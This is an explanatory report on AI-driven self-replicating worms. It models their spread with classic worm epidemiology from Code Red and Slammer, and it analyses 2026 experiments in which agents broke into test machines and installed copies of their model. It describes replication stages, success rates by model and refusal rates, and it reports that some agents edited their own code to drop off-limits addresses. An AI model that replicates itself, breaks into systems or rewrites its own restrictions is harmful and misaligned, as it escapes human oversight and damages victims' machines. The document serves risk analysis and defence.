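# Inference Cost and the Spread of Self-Replicating AI Agents

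## What a self-replicating AI agent is, and what one infection costs

A self-replicating AI agent is software that uses an AI model to break into a computer, installs a working copy of itself there and starts the copy, which then spreads to other computers. It is a new kind of computer worm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines a worm as malicious software that moves from one system to another on its own, so the attacker does not have to compromise each one separately. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that disrupted perhaps a tenth of the computers then online.

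Until recently, worms driven by AI models were only a forecast. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models with RepliBench, a set of tasks covering four skills: obtaining resources, getting a model's files out of where they are stored, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there. The models completed many of the tasks, but Black and colleagues judged that they posed no credible threat of self-replication. About a year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues 2026, from the research group Palisade) and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues 2026, a Toronto-led team) each described agents that broke into test machines and left working copies behind.

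### Models, accelerators and harnesses

The AI model in such an agent is a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training sets the values of its billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it produces its output one token at a time, running a new calculation for each. Running a trained model is called inference. Longer reasoning takes more inference because the model has more tokens to read and write.

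Inference at a useful speed usually requires an accelerator, meaning a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip with enough fast memory to hold the weights. One accelerator can often serve several requests at once. An inference slot is the capacity to serve one request at a time.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own hardware. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse requests, limit use or close accounts. Developers have no such control over downloaded models. In both of the 2026 experiments, the agent copies that spread ran open-weight models.

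A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a harness, which is ordinary software that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line, feeds the results back in as new text, and repeats. The harness also keeps notes, since a model can take in only so much text at once. Earlier evaluators had concluded that small models were too weak for this kind of attack, but the worm built by Guan and colleagues, a Toronto-led team, ran on a model that fits on a single GPU. They argue that the harness made this possible. Their harness also adds to the cost of inference, because it splits each step of an attack into separate model calls that plan, act and review.

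### The stages of an infection

To infect a machine, the agent finds one it can reach, works out what it runs and where it might be weak, gains access, installs a copy of itself, and starts the copy. Most of the inference goes into analyzing the machine and breaking in, as the agent tries something, reads the result, and revises its plan. Installation also takes some reasoning because machines have different software already installed, but much of the time is spent waiting for files to arrive.

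An attempt succeeds only if it completes the last stage, getting a copy running on the new machine. Air and colleagues recorded a success only when the model on that machine answered a request, and many of their agents took full control of a machine but then failed to get a copy running. Such a break-in may still be useful to the attacker, but it uses up inference without spreading the worm.

The person who writes a classic worm does the reasoning beforehand. They find a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens a system's security, and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. The worm then runs the same exploit against every machine it can reach. Each try can take a fraction of a second and uses almost no computation. Once a machine's owner installs a patch, an update that fixes the flaw, the exploit no longer works on that machine. David Lie, a computer security researcher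 at the University of Toronto, says in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) that older worms could only follow their designer's instructions, whereas the AI worm described in the article can learn.

This difference changes what an attacker needs at the start. Halstead and Righetti limit their risk model to worms that "cannot agentically change their code after release", and for those they find that the hard part is producing an exploit that works without a click from the victim, gives a high level of remote control, and is effective against more than 10 million systems. Very few people can produce one. An agent that works out a new attack for each machine can use much simpler weaknesses, such as a default password on one machine and an outdated server on the next. Fixing one of these leaves the other open. A machine that withstood one attempt may also fall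 to a later one, because a model's output varies from run to run.

The agent spreads more slowly than a worm with a fixed exploit. WannaCry, a worm of that kind, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. The Toronto-led worm took about five days to reach half of a test network of 33 machines. The two settings are too different for a precise comparison, but Guan and colleagues clearly attribute their worm's slowness to the hundreds of model calls it made for each target.

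### Money, computation and time

"Cost" can mean three things here, and classic worms gave nobody much reason to keep them apart.

One cost is money, which an attacker who rents hardware pays by the hour. Air and colleagues put the price at $1–2 an hour for the single A100 GPU that ran their smaller models, and $5–8 an hour for the two H100s that ran their largest.

Another is the computation used, whoever pays for it. A convenient unit is the slot-hour, which is one inference slot busy for one hour. The inference cost per infection, written *W*, is the number of slot-hours used per successful new infection, with failed attempts included. Suppose each attempt occupies one slot for a time *τ* and succeeds with probability *p*. On average it then takes 1/*p* attempts to get one success, so

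*W* = *τ* / *p*.

Elapsed time is the number of hours between one infection and the next. It depends on *W* and on how many of the worm's slots are working at once.

An example with round numbers shows how the three differ. Assume that an attempt takes one hour and holds its slot throughout, that one attempt in three succeeds, and that targets are plentiful. *W* is then 3 slot-hours. For the rented case, assume one slot on one A100 at the prices above.

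| Hardware | Money per infection | Computation per infection (*W*) | Average time between infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rented slot | $3–6 | 3 slot-hours | 3 hours |
| One stolen slot | $0 | 3 slot-hours | 3 hours |
| Ten stolen slots | $0 | 3 slot-hours | 18 minutes |

Stealing the hardware eliminates the attacker's monetary cost but does not change *W*. Guan and colleagues can therefore write that the attacker's marginal cost (the cost of one more infection) is zero while also reporting a worm that took days to spread through a small network. The victims pay for the electricity and the hardware, but a stolen GPU produces tokens no faster than a rented one, and a worm that holds five GPUs can work on only as many targets at once as those five can serve.

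Guan and colleagues point out that classic worms also had a marginal cost near zero. Each infection by a classic worm took almost no computation either, so the remaining limits on its spread were things like network capacity and the supply of vulnerable machines. An AI agent's monetary cost per infection can also be near zero, but the computation it needs is not.

Ten slots reduce the average gap between infections to 18 minutes, but each attempt still takes an hour, and a new copy can't begin its own attacks until the attempt that creates it has finished. This limit is easy to miss in the table. Adding slots allows more attempts to run in parallel, but each attempt gets shorter only if some part of it gets faster.

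Part of that hour may go to copying files rather than reasoning. The largest model that Air and colleagues used is about 119 gigabytes. Copying it would take about 16 minutes over a connection that sustains one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. The model has little to do during the transfer, so its slot could serve another attack. Air and colleagues report that a whole replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. Cheaper inference would shorten the reasoning part of that time but not the file transfer.

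### What gets copied

How much there is to copy, and whose hardware does the reasoning afterwards, depends on the kind of replicator.

A weight-carrying replicator copies the entire model to each new machine. The open-weight agents in the Palisade experiments copied the weights, the software that runs them and the harness, usually straight from the attacking machine. In a minority of runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, though its instructions didn't suggest doing so. The new copy needs nothing further from its parent or from any AI company, and it adds inference capacity because it runs on the victim's accelerator. But the victim's machine must have a suitable accelerator, and Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have one.

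The copy need not be the same model as the attacker. Air and colleagues also tested Claude and GPT models, which have no access to their own weights, so they had them install Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at the task than the Qwen model it installed, and in such cases the first generation's performance is a poor guide to the second's.

The usual objection to this kind of worm is the size of its files, which seems right for the largest models but is weaker for small ones. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that hundreds of gigabytes moving across a monitored company network would look suspicious. The 119 gigabytes belong to a model with 122 billion parameters (another word for the weights), or about one byte per parameter. At that rate, a model with 9 billion parameters would take up about 9 gigabytes.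 In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that a model of that size could get inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They think small weight-carrying replicators may soon be possible on cheap household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. These would spread slowly, with the number of infections doubling over days.

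A harness-only replicator copies only the small amount of software around the model and sends its requests for reasoning to a model running elsewhere. Almost any computer can host it, including devices far too weak to run a language model. However, each new copy needs inference and supplies none. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, the provider can also cut off the replicator's access.

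The Toronto-led design combines the two. The worm sets up its own copy of the model on any machine with a suitable GPU. On other machines it installs only the harness and sends the reasoning to infected machines that have GPUs. These other machines use the worm's computing power without adding to it, so you can't tell how fast the worm can go from the number of infected machines.

A text worm is a passage of text, in an email for instance, that gets an AI agent reading it to pass it on to other agents. It installs no software. The recipient's own model does the inference in the course of its ordinary work, so the extra computation per infection can be as little as reading and sending one message. Air and colleagues class this as a different threat model from an AI model that copies itself. Guan and colleagues similarly distinguish text worms, in which the language model is mainly the environment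 the worm spreads through or its target, from attacks that depend on the model working out how to break into a machine.

For replicators that break into machines, reasoning is a large part of the cost of an infection, and in the Toronto-led experiment it determined the worm's speed. Guan and colleagues say this gives defenders more time to respond than a classic worm would, but they expect that time to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient. How fast it shrinks depends partly on how much of each attempt consists of steps that cheaper inference does not speed up, and on how much the worm's supply of slots grows as it spreads.

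## How classic models describe the spread of a computer worm

After the fast worms Code Red (2001) and Slammer (2003), computer scientists worked out how quickly such programs spread, taking most of the mathematics from the study of infectious disease. Their models describe a worm that carries one fixed exploit and tries it on random addresses, so its speed depends only on how fast it tries addresses and how many of them belong to vulnerable machines.

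### Growth without removal

Suppose that *N* hosts (computers on the network) have the flaw, and that each infected host tries, or scans, *v* random addresses an hour. The internet's addressing scheme at the time had room for 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion, so one scan finds a vulnerable host with probability *N* / 2³². At the start of an outbreak, each infected host therefore infects

*K* = *v* · *N* / 2³²

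others per hour. Later, some scans reach hosts that already have the worm. If *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable hosts, only a fraction 1 − *i* of the hits produce a new infection, and the infected share grows at the rate

d*i*/d*t* = *K* · *i* · (1 − *i*).

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) derived this equation for Code Red in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*. Epidemiologists call it the susceptible-infected or SI model, because a host is either susceptible or infected and an infected host stays that way. The paper also simulated a worm that made 10 scans a second, with 300,000 hosts vulnerable to it. The formula gives *K* ≈ 2.5 per hour for that worm, and the simulated outbreak followed the curve for *K* = 2.6.

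The equation has an exact solution. Dividing both sides by *i*(1 − *i*) and integrating gives

ln(*i* / (1 − *i*)) = *K*(*t* − *T*),

where *T* is the time at which the worm has reached half of the vulnerable hosts. So the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts grows exponentially for the whole outbreak. Solving for *i* gives

*i* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*K*(*t* − *T*))).

Early on, almost every vulnerable host is still uninfected, so the number of infections also grows exponentially. The growth rate *r* equals *K*, and the doubling time is ln 2 / *K*, or about 0.69 / *K*. Growth then slows as uninfected hosts become scarce, which gives the curve an S shape. The table illustrates this for *K* = 1.8 per hour, 360,000 vulnerable hosts and one host infected at the start.

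| Hours since start | Infected hosts | Share of vulnerable hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 37 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1,300 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 43,000 | 12% |
| 7 | 163,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 300,000 | 83% |
| 10 | 358,000 | 99.5% |

The worm takes about seven hours to infect half of the hosts, and for most of that time it has infected less than 1% of them. If there were ten times as many vulnerable hosts and *K* stayed the same, reaching half would take only about 1.3 hours longer.

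### Removal, the threshold and early extinction

In a real outbreak people clean, patch and disconnect machines. The susceptible-infected-removed or SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published for human epidemics in 1927, allows for this by adding hosts that no longer spread the infection and cannot catch it again. If *u* is the share of hosts still susceptible and *γ* is the removal rate, then

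d*u*/d*t* = −*K* · *i* · *u*

d*i*/d*t* = *K* · *i* · *u* − *γ* · *i*.

At the start *u* is close to 1, so the growth rate is *r* = *K* − *γ*. A host stays infected for an average time of 1/*γ* and infects *K* others per unit of time, so the reproduction number is *R* = *K* / *γ*. The outbreak grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. As susceptible hosts run out, each infected host causes only *R* · *u* new infections, and the number of infected hosts starts to fall once *u* drops below 1/*R*.

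*R* falls to 1 when infected hosts are removed after an average time of 1/*K*, which is 33 minutes for a worm with *K* = 1.8 per hour. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) expresses the same threshold in scans. One scan in 11,930 found a host that Code Red could infect, so the worm would have been certain to die out if no infected host had made more than 11,930 scans in total, regardless of speed.

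A worm with a low *r* can still have a high *R*. If each infected host infects one other a day and stays infected for 20 days, the worm's *R* is 20. A worm with *K* = 1.8 per hour whose hosts stay infected for ten hours has an *R* of 18. Infections double every 17 or 18 hours with the first worm and every 24 minutes with the second. The first worm is no closer to dying out, but it gives people far more time to react.

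Even when *R* is above 1, an outbreak that starts from one host can end there, because someone may clean that host before it infects another. Let *q* be the chance that the outbreak dies out early. The first thing to happen to the host is either removal, with probability *γ* / (*K* + *γ*), or a new infection, with probability *K* / (*K* + *γ*). Removal ends the outbreak. A new infection leaves two infected hosts, and the outbreak now dies out only if the chains of infection from both of them do, which has probability *q*². So

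*q* = *γ* / (*K* + *γ*) + *q*² · *K* / (*K* + *γ*).

The solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* = *γ* / *K*, which is 1/*R*. If *R* is 1 or less, extinction is certain. If *R* is above 1, the chance of early extinction is 1/*R* from one host and (1/*R*)ⁿ from *n* hosts. With *R* = 2, half the outbreaks that start from one host die out early, but only about one in a thousand does if the attacker starts with ten hosts.

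*Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) simulated outbreaks starting from one case in a population of 1,000, with *R* = 2. Almost all ended with either 20 or fewer infections or between 700 and 860, so the average size is a poor guide to any particular outbreak. The 1/*R* formula for the chance that an outbreak dies out early also depends on infected hosts being equally likely to be removed at every moment. If every host stayed infected for the same fixed time, about 20% of outbreaks with *R* = 2 would die out early rather than 50%, though the threshold for a large outbreak would still be *R* = 1.

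Chance also affects the timing of an outbreak. In *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*, Rohloff and Başar simulated a worm like Code Red spreading from a single host. The infection curves had nearly the same shape, but some runs reached the halfway point hours before others. When half of the hosts were infected at the start, the runs were almost identical.

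The time a worm takes to reach a large number of hosts varies mainly because of the first few infections, which take the longest and vary the most. If each infected host infects *K* others per hour, the average wait for the next infection is about 1/(*K* · *j*) hours when *j* hosts are infected. Adding up the variances of these waits gives a standard deviation of about 1.3/*K* hours for the time needed to reach any large number of hosts, and the wait for the first new infection accounts for about 60% of the variance. The standard deviation is about 43 minutes when *K* is 1.8 per hour, and 31 hours when each host infects one other a day.

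The smooth equations therefore describe an outbreak among hundreds of thousands of hosts well once a few hundred are infected. They are much less accurate for a test network like the 33 machines in the Toronto-led experiment, where the number of infected hosts is always small.

### Fitting the models to Code Red

On July 19, 2001, Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. A version that appeared the week before had spread slowly because a fault in its random number generator made every infected machine scan the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly repeated scans that older copies had made. The July 19 version chose different addresses on each machine, as the SI model assumes.

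Staniford and colleagues fitted the SI curve to the scans arriving each hour at one organization, the Chemical Abstracts Service. They got *K* = 1.8 per hour, with the halfway point just before 17:00 UTC. The worm had begun to spread at about 10:00, so it took about seven hours to reach that point, which agrees well with the table. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red* (2002), counted infected hosts instead, mainly by recording scans of a block that contained one in every 256 internet addresses. They compared their data with a curve that has *K* = 1.6.

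The formula for *K* agrees with the worm's observed scan rate only to within a factor of about two. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts, a *K* of 1.6 to 1.8 requires between five and six scans a second from each infected host. Moore, Shannon and Brown observed about 11 probes a second, which would give *K* = 3.3. One possible reason for the gap is that a computer resends its opening packet when it gets no answer, so several of the probes they counted could be packets from a single scan.

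The worm was designed to stop at midnight UTC and start again on August 1. For the August outbreak, Staniford and colleagues estimated a *K* of only about 0.7, and they concluded that people had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines in the meantime. But Moore, Shannon and Brown checked a daily sample of previously infected machines and found that only about 32% had the patch before the worm returned. Network filters and machines that were switched off may explain some of the difference. *K* combines the scan rate with the number of hosts a scan can reach, so a change in *K* doesn't show which of them changed.

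The SI curve also doesn't match the data from late on July 19. In the model, scanning levels off once the worm has infected nearly all the vulnerable hosts, but the measured scanning fell from about 20:00 UTC until midnight. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) attributes the fall to people removing both infected and susceptible machines, and to the flood of scans overloading some routers, which slowed the remaining copies. The paper models the congestion by multiplying *K* by (1 − *i*)³, where *i* is the share of hosts currently infected. With 30% of hosts infected, each one then spreads the worm at about a third of its original rate.

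In the two-factor model by Zou and colleagues, Code Red had infected only about 60% of the susceptible hosts by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues thought it was close to saturation. The two-factor model fits the data better, but Zou and colleagues chose its parameters to match those data, so the fit is weak evidence of how much people removing hosts or attacks slowing down affected the spread. They also cite more than 150,000 infected machines that went silent before midnight. Moore, Shannon and Brown, who collected those data, report that most infected machines went silent in the last hour of the day, and they attribute the large rise in silent machines to the worm's programmed stop. The disagreement shows that a flattening curve is poor evidence of how many vulnerable hosts exist, since either effect can also flatten it.

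### Connection delays and bandwidth

Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies. Each infected machine ran 99 threads, or parallel tasks, that scanned for new victims. A thread had to open a connection to an address before it could send the exploit, and if nothing answered, it waited 21 seconds before giving up. If every scan had gone unanswered, the 99 threads together could have made 99/21, or about 4.7, scans a second. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts, that rate gives *K* ≈ 1.4, not far below the fitted values. A faster internet connection would have made little difference, because the threads had very little data to send.

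Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, didn't have to wait for replies. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that a single 404-byte packet could trigger, so an infected machine could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that infected hosts initially averaged about 4,000 scans a second each, and the fastest host observed made 26,000. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000.

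The two limits also behave differently as a worm grows. Code Red's threads did not slow one another down while waiting for replies, so each new host added its full scan rate until routers began to fail. Slammer's copies competed for the same network links, and their combined rate peaked after about three minutes at just over 55 million scans a second. If 75,000 hosts had each kept up 4,000 scans a second, the total would have been 300 million. *K* therefore fell while many vulnerable hosts were still uninfected, and the SI curve, which had fitted the early data very well, stopped fitting.

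The slowdown came too late to make much difference to the outcome. Moore, Paxson and colleagues report that network operators began to filter Slammer's packets within an hour, but the worm had reached almost every host it could infect long before then.

### A mismatch in the published doubling times

Moore, Paxson and colleagues give Code Red a doubling time of about 37 minutes, which does not agree with the growth rates fitted to the same outbreak. In their earlier report on Slammer, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), they estimated that each host initially infected 7 others per minute. They called this equivalent to a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, but those two figures don't agree either.

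| Worm | Fitted or estimated *K* | 1/*K* | Doubling time, ln 2 / *K* | Published doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 1.6 per hour | 37.5 minutes | 26 minutes | about 37 minutes |
| Code Red | 1.8 per hour | 33 minutes | 23 minutes | about 37 minutes |
| Slammer | 7 per minute | 8.6 seconds | 5.9 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

Both published figures match 1/*K*, the average time one host takes to infect another. In that time, each original host produces one copy on average, but the copies also infect hosts, so the total grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, rather than doubling.

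The 37-minute doubling time for Code Red was most likely calculated from *K* = 1.6 without the factor ln 2. The explanation for Slammer is less clear. If the researchers measured the 8.5 seconds directly, the doubling time is right and *K* should be 4.9 per minute rather than 7. The scan rate doesn't show which value of *K* is right, because 4,000 scans a second gives *K* ≈ 4.2 with 75,000 vulnerable hosts and 6.7 with the 120,000 that Sellke and colleagues assume.

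The error matters more the longer growth continues. Over six hours, a doubling time of 26 minutes multiplies the number of infections by about 15,000, while one of 37 minutes multiplies it by about 850.

### What changes when the worm has to reason

Code Red's main difficulty was finding victims. An infected host made thousands of scans for each vulnerable machine it found, then needed only one short exchange to break in. For a reasoning agent, most of the work comes after it finds a machine. The density of vulnerable hosts among all internet addresses therefore has little effect on how fast the agent spreads, and *K* depends mainly on how long an attempt takes, how often it succeeds and how many attempts can run at once.

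The SI equation treats infection as instantaneous once a scan finds a target. This was nearly true for Code Red, which sent only about 4 kilobytes to each target, while the number of infected machines doubled about every 26 minutes. The Palisade agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each infection. This delay before each new copy can attack slows growth, so ln 2 / *K* no longer gives the doubling time.

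A delay alone doesn't stop a worm, though. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, lay dormant for a day on each new host. Moore, Shannon and Brown point out that it could still infect a large number of machines. A delay doesn't change the threshold at *R* = 1, because *R* counts new infections regardless of when they happen.

The classic models also assume every vulnerable host is equally easy to infect. This is reasonable for a fixed exploit, because a machine either has the flaw or doesn't, and *N* is the number of machines that have it. A reasoning agent has a different chance of success on each machine and may succeed on a second attempt after failing the first, so there is no fixed set of vulnerable hosts to count. It also tends to infect the easiest machines first, so the remaining ones are harder on average.

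Random scanning also makes every vulnerable host an equally likely target. CodeRedII instead sent seven-eighths of its scans to addresses near its own. Staniford and colleagues thought this preference made a worm much harder to model, but Moore, Shannon and colleagues argued in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that adjusting *K* was enough. This may not be enough for an agent that chooses its next target from what it finds on the machine it has just entered, because the hosts it can reach depend on which machine it is on.

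The classic models assume that every infected host attacks at the same rate, and of all their assumptions this one fits a reasoning agent least. Real hosts never attacked at the same rate, as Slammer's range of scan rates shows, but an average worked well enough because random scans reached fast and slow machines alike, and the mix stayed roughly the same as the worm spread. An average works less well for the Toronto-led design, in which infected machines without a suitable GPU compete for inference slots on those that have one, much as Slammer's copies competed for bandwidth. The SI and SIR equations count infected hosts rather than slots, so they can greatly overstate how fast such a worm will grow.

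## What laboratory experiments with AI worms have measured

Two experiments from 2026 provide the first evidence on attempt times and success rates for agents that break into machines and copy themselves. Guan and colleagues ran a worm in a simulated company network for a week at a time. Air and colleagues measured how often an agent could get from one machine to the next, then let one agent do it three times in a row. Guan's worm took days to spread through a small network, while Air's agent made a new copy in under an hour.

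### Earlier replication tests

Earlier researchers had tested whether AI agents could copy themselves without requiring them to break into another machine first. A group at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two AI systems, one of them driven by a Meta model, had replicated themselves with no human help. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up in which a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of trials. The agent in that study already had access to the target machine.

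RepliBench covered more of the replication process, but its 201 tasks, written by Black and colleagues, tested parts of it separately. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that published the benchmark, reported that the models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on it and to keep their access. The institute cautioned that a model could pass every task and still fail at the whole process.

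### The Toronto-led test network

Guan and colleagues built a network of 33 virtual machines, simulated computers running on shared hardware. The network had 20 Linux servers and workstations, five more Linux machines that stood in for hosts with GPUs, four Windows machines, and four simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. Every machine had at least one planted weakness. Some were published software flaws, and others were common mistakes such as a default password or a badly configured service. The team also provided an ordinary user's login as the starting point on a few machines.

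The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case. They wanted to measure how well the agent could reason about individual weaknesses, so it did not have to find rare vulnerable machines or avoid defenders.

The experiment consisted of 15 runs of seven days each. Each run began with one copy of the worm on one machine. The worm had no information about the rest of the network, and nobody intervened after the start. It used an open-weight model from 2025 without further training. The harness limited the number of steps a copy could take at each stage of an attack, and a copy that reached the limit without breaking in had to pick another target. Copies reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine, and they shared any passwords they found.

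A machine counted as exploited only when the agent had full administrator control of it. Guan and colleagues note that a worm doesn't need this much control to copy itself, so their criterion probably slowed the worm.

The agents could also edit their own code, and sometimes did. Several removed a machine from the list of off-limits addresses in their own software, though controls outside the virtual machines still blocked them. Because a worm that rewrites itself might also corrupt its logs, the team logged in to every machine after each run to check for a running copy and other traces.

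### How far and how fast the worm spread

Across 15 runs, the worm identified the weakness on an average of 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a working copy on 20.4. The number of copies varied by about 3 either way between runs. In ten of the runs, a setup error left one machine impossible to exploit, so the worm could have reached at most 32.

The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. Guan and colleagues report 73.8%, probably because they divided by 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had identified. Their figure of 61.8% for machines with a working copy of the worm is correct.

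The worm took about five days to reach half of the network. If that means 16 or 17 machines with working copies, it added just over three a day until then and about two a day for the rest of the week. Over the whole week, it made a new copy about every 8 hours. Guan and colleagues describe the growth as linear at first, then slowing as the harder machines remained. The rate did not rise as copies accumulated, whereas in the classic models the number of new infections per day rises with the number of infected hosts until targets become scarce.

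The chains of infection were short. The longest one in a run had 5.1 links on average and never more than seven.

An AI worm tested by University of Toronto researchers took control of 70% of a network in the average run. Every machine on that network had a known weakness, and nobody was defending any of them. But the university's press release, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, says that the worm "can seize control of an entire network".

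Guan and colleagues left one run out of their averages. In that run, they had accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords for the test network with the worm's code. The agent found the passwords and shared them with the other copies, and the worm began to spread much faster. After 80 hours the team shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and set off a second wave.

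This is only one run, but it is a useful comparison because the network and software were the same as in the other runs. The main difference was that the agents no longer had to work out how to break in. The sudden increase in speed supports the view that break-ins took up most of the worm's time. It also means that a slow worm could start spreading quickly after finding one badly stored password file.

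### Success rates at each stage

Guan and colleagues report a success rate for each of the three stages of an attack, but the rates do not all have the same denominator.

| Stage | Reported rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the machine's weakness | 82% | all attempts |
| Gaining administrator control | 44% | all attempts |
| Starting a working copy | 88% | machines under administrator control |

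The chance that an attempt produces a working copy is 0.44 × 0.88, or about 39%. The 44% already includes failures at the first stage, so multiplying all three rates would count those failures twice. Once an agent had identified the weakness, it gained control about 54% of the time. This agrees with the paper's separate rates of 52% for published flaws and 55% for common mistakes.

The 44% is harder to reconcile with the paper's count of attempts on each machine, which adds up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. Averaging the success rates of the 33 machines gives about 45%, so the published figure most likely gives each machine equal weight, as Guan and colleagues say they do for some of their other rates. Equal weighting is a fair way to measure the agent's skill, because easy machines are compromised quickly and then add no more attempts to the count, while hard ones add repeated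 failures. But the worm uses inference on every attempt, so the inference cost per infection depends on the 34% rate. The 15 runs produced about 306 working copies from 996 attempts, or a little over three attempts per copy.

Success rates for individual machines ranged from about 2% to 100%. The worm broke into the easiest machine in all 15 attempts, but into the two hardest only once each, in 54 and 49 attempts. The six machines with the lowest success rates accounted for 31% of all attempts but fewer than 6% of successes. Breaking in was easiest when the agent already had an ordinary user's access and only had to extend it. Web applications, Windows machines and machines that required a password from elsewhere in the network were harder.

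In 66% of failed break-ins, the agent found the right weakness and chose a suitable technique but then made a coding mistake, such as a syntax error or a wrong setting. In another 25%, it identified the kind of weakness the machine had but could not locate it. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these mistakes, which would raise the probability of success even if inference got no cheaper.

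Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness could look up published descriptions of these flaws, and the agent gained control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). This is well above the network's average, so the worm evidently didn't depend on flaws that the model had seen in training.

The 88% figure for starting a copy depends heavily on tools the researchers wrote. During development, the model kept making errors when it installed the software by itself, so the team built tools that carry out most of the installation and had the model handle unusual problems. The 82% figure also depends on another language model's judgment of whether the agent's description of a weakness matched the real one.

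### Where the worm's inference came from

Guan and colleagues describe a worm that runs its model on the GPUs it captures. In the 15 main runs, however, all the agents sent their requests to one shared pool, because the team had 30 GPUs and wanted to do the runs in parallel. Each of the 20 newer cards could serve about six requests at once and each of the ten A100s about three, for a total of about 150, or ten per run.

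A run therefore had about ten slots from the start, as if the worm had already captured two or three GPUs elsewhere. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who started with a single GPU might get slower results. The arrangement may also have slowed the worm later, because when the worm took over one of the five machines that stood in for GPU hosts, it launched extra copies but gained no slots. This is one reason the growth was linear.

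Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure because surviving copies can send their requests to other captured GPUs. In the main runs, though, each copy passed its requests back through its parent and earlier ancestors to the first machine, which forwarded them to the pool. So the runs don't show how well the worm would keep working if it lost the hosts that run its model.

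The team tested the missing step separately, with real GPUs attached to the five hosts. They gave the agent administrator access and asked it to install the model, start it, and launch a copy of the worm that used it. The agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). On the same hosts, it succeeded 93.8% of the time at launching an ordinary copy that relied on the shared pool. Guan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the extra software that a model server needs, and think a more polished harness would close much of it.

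The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 51% to 82%. In the main runs, the worm gained control of these five hosts in 56 of 108 attempts. As an illustration, if breaking in and setting up the model are independent, multiplying their success rates gives about a 36% chance that an attempt on a GPU host ends with a new model server. The experiments never combined the two steps, so they did not measure how much faster the worm would spread as it captured more GPUs.

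### The Palisade replication runs

Air and colleagues combined the two steps, but on one target at a time. Each run had an attacking machine and a target machine running a web application. The application had a single, fairly simple flaw and stored a login for the machine it ran on. The researchers named the target in the prompt and told the agent to break in, find the login and copy the whole model to the target. The agent had to work out for itself what the flaw was, how to exploit it, and how to transfer and install the files.

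The researchers carried out more than 1,000 runs in all. The table shows results on the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. The Claude and GPT models installed the largest Qwen model rather than themselves.

| Model | Total runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
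| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals raises the success rate considerably for some models. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it tried and 15% of all its runs. For the largest Qwen model, the figures were 19% and 7%. The higher figures are reasonable estimates of what a model can do when it complies. A worm's success probability would have to count refusals as failures, since a copy that refuses to attack doesn't spread. The number of refusals is hard to predict, because Air and colleagues found that they were inconsistent and depended on how the prompt described the task.

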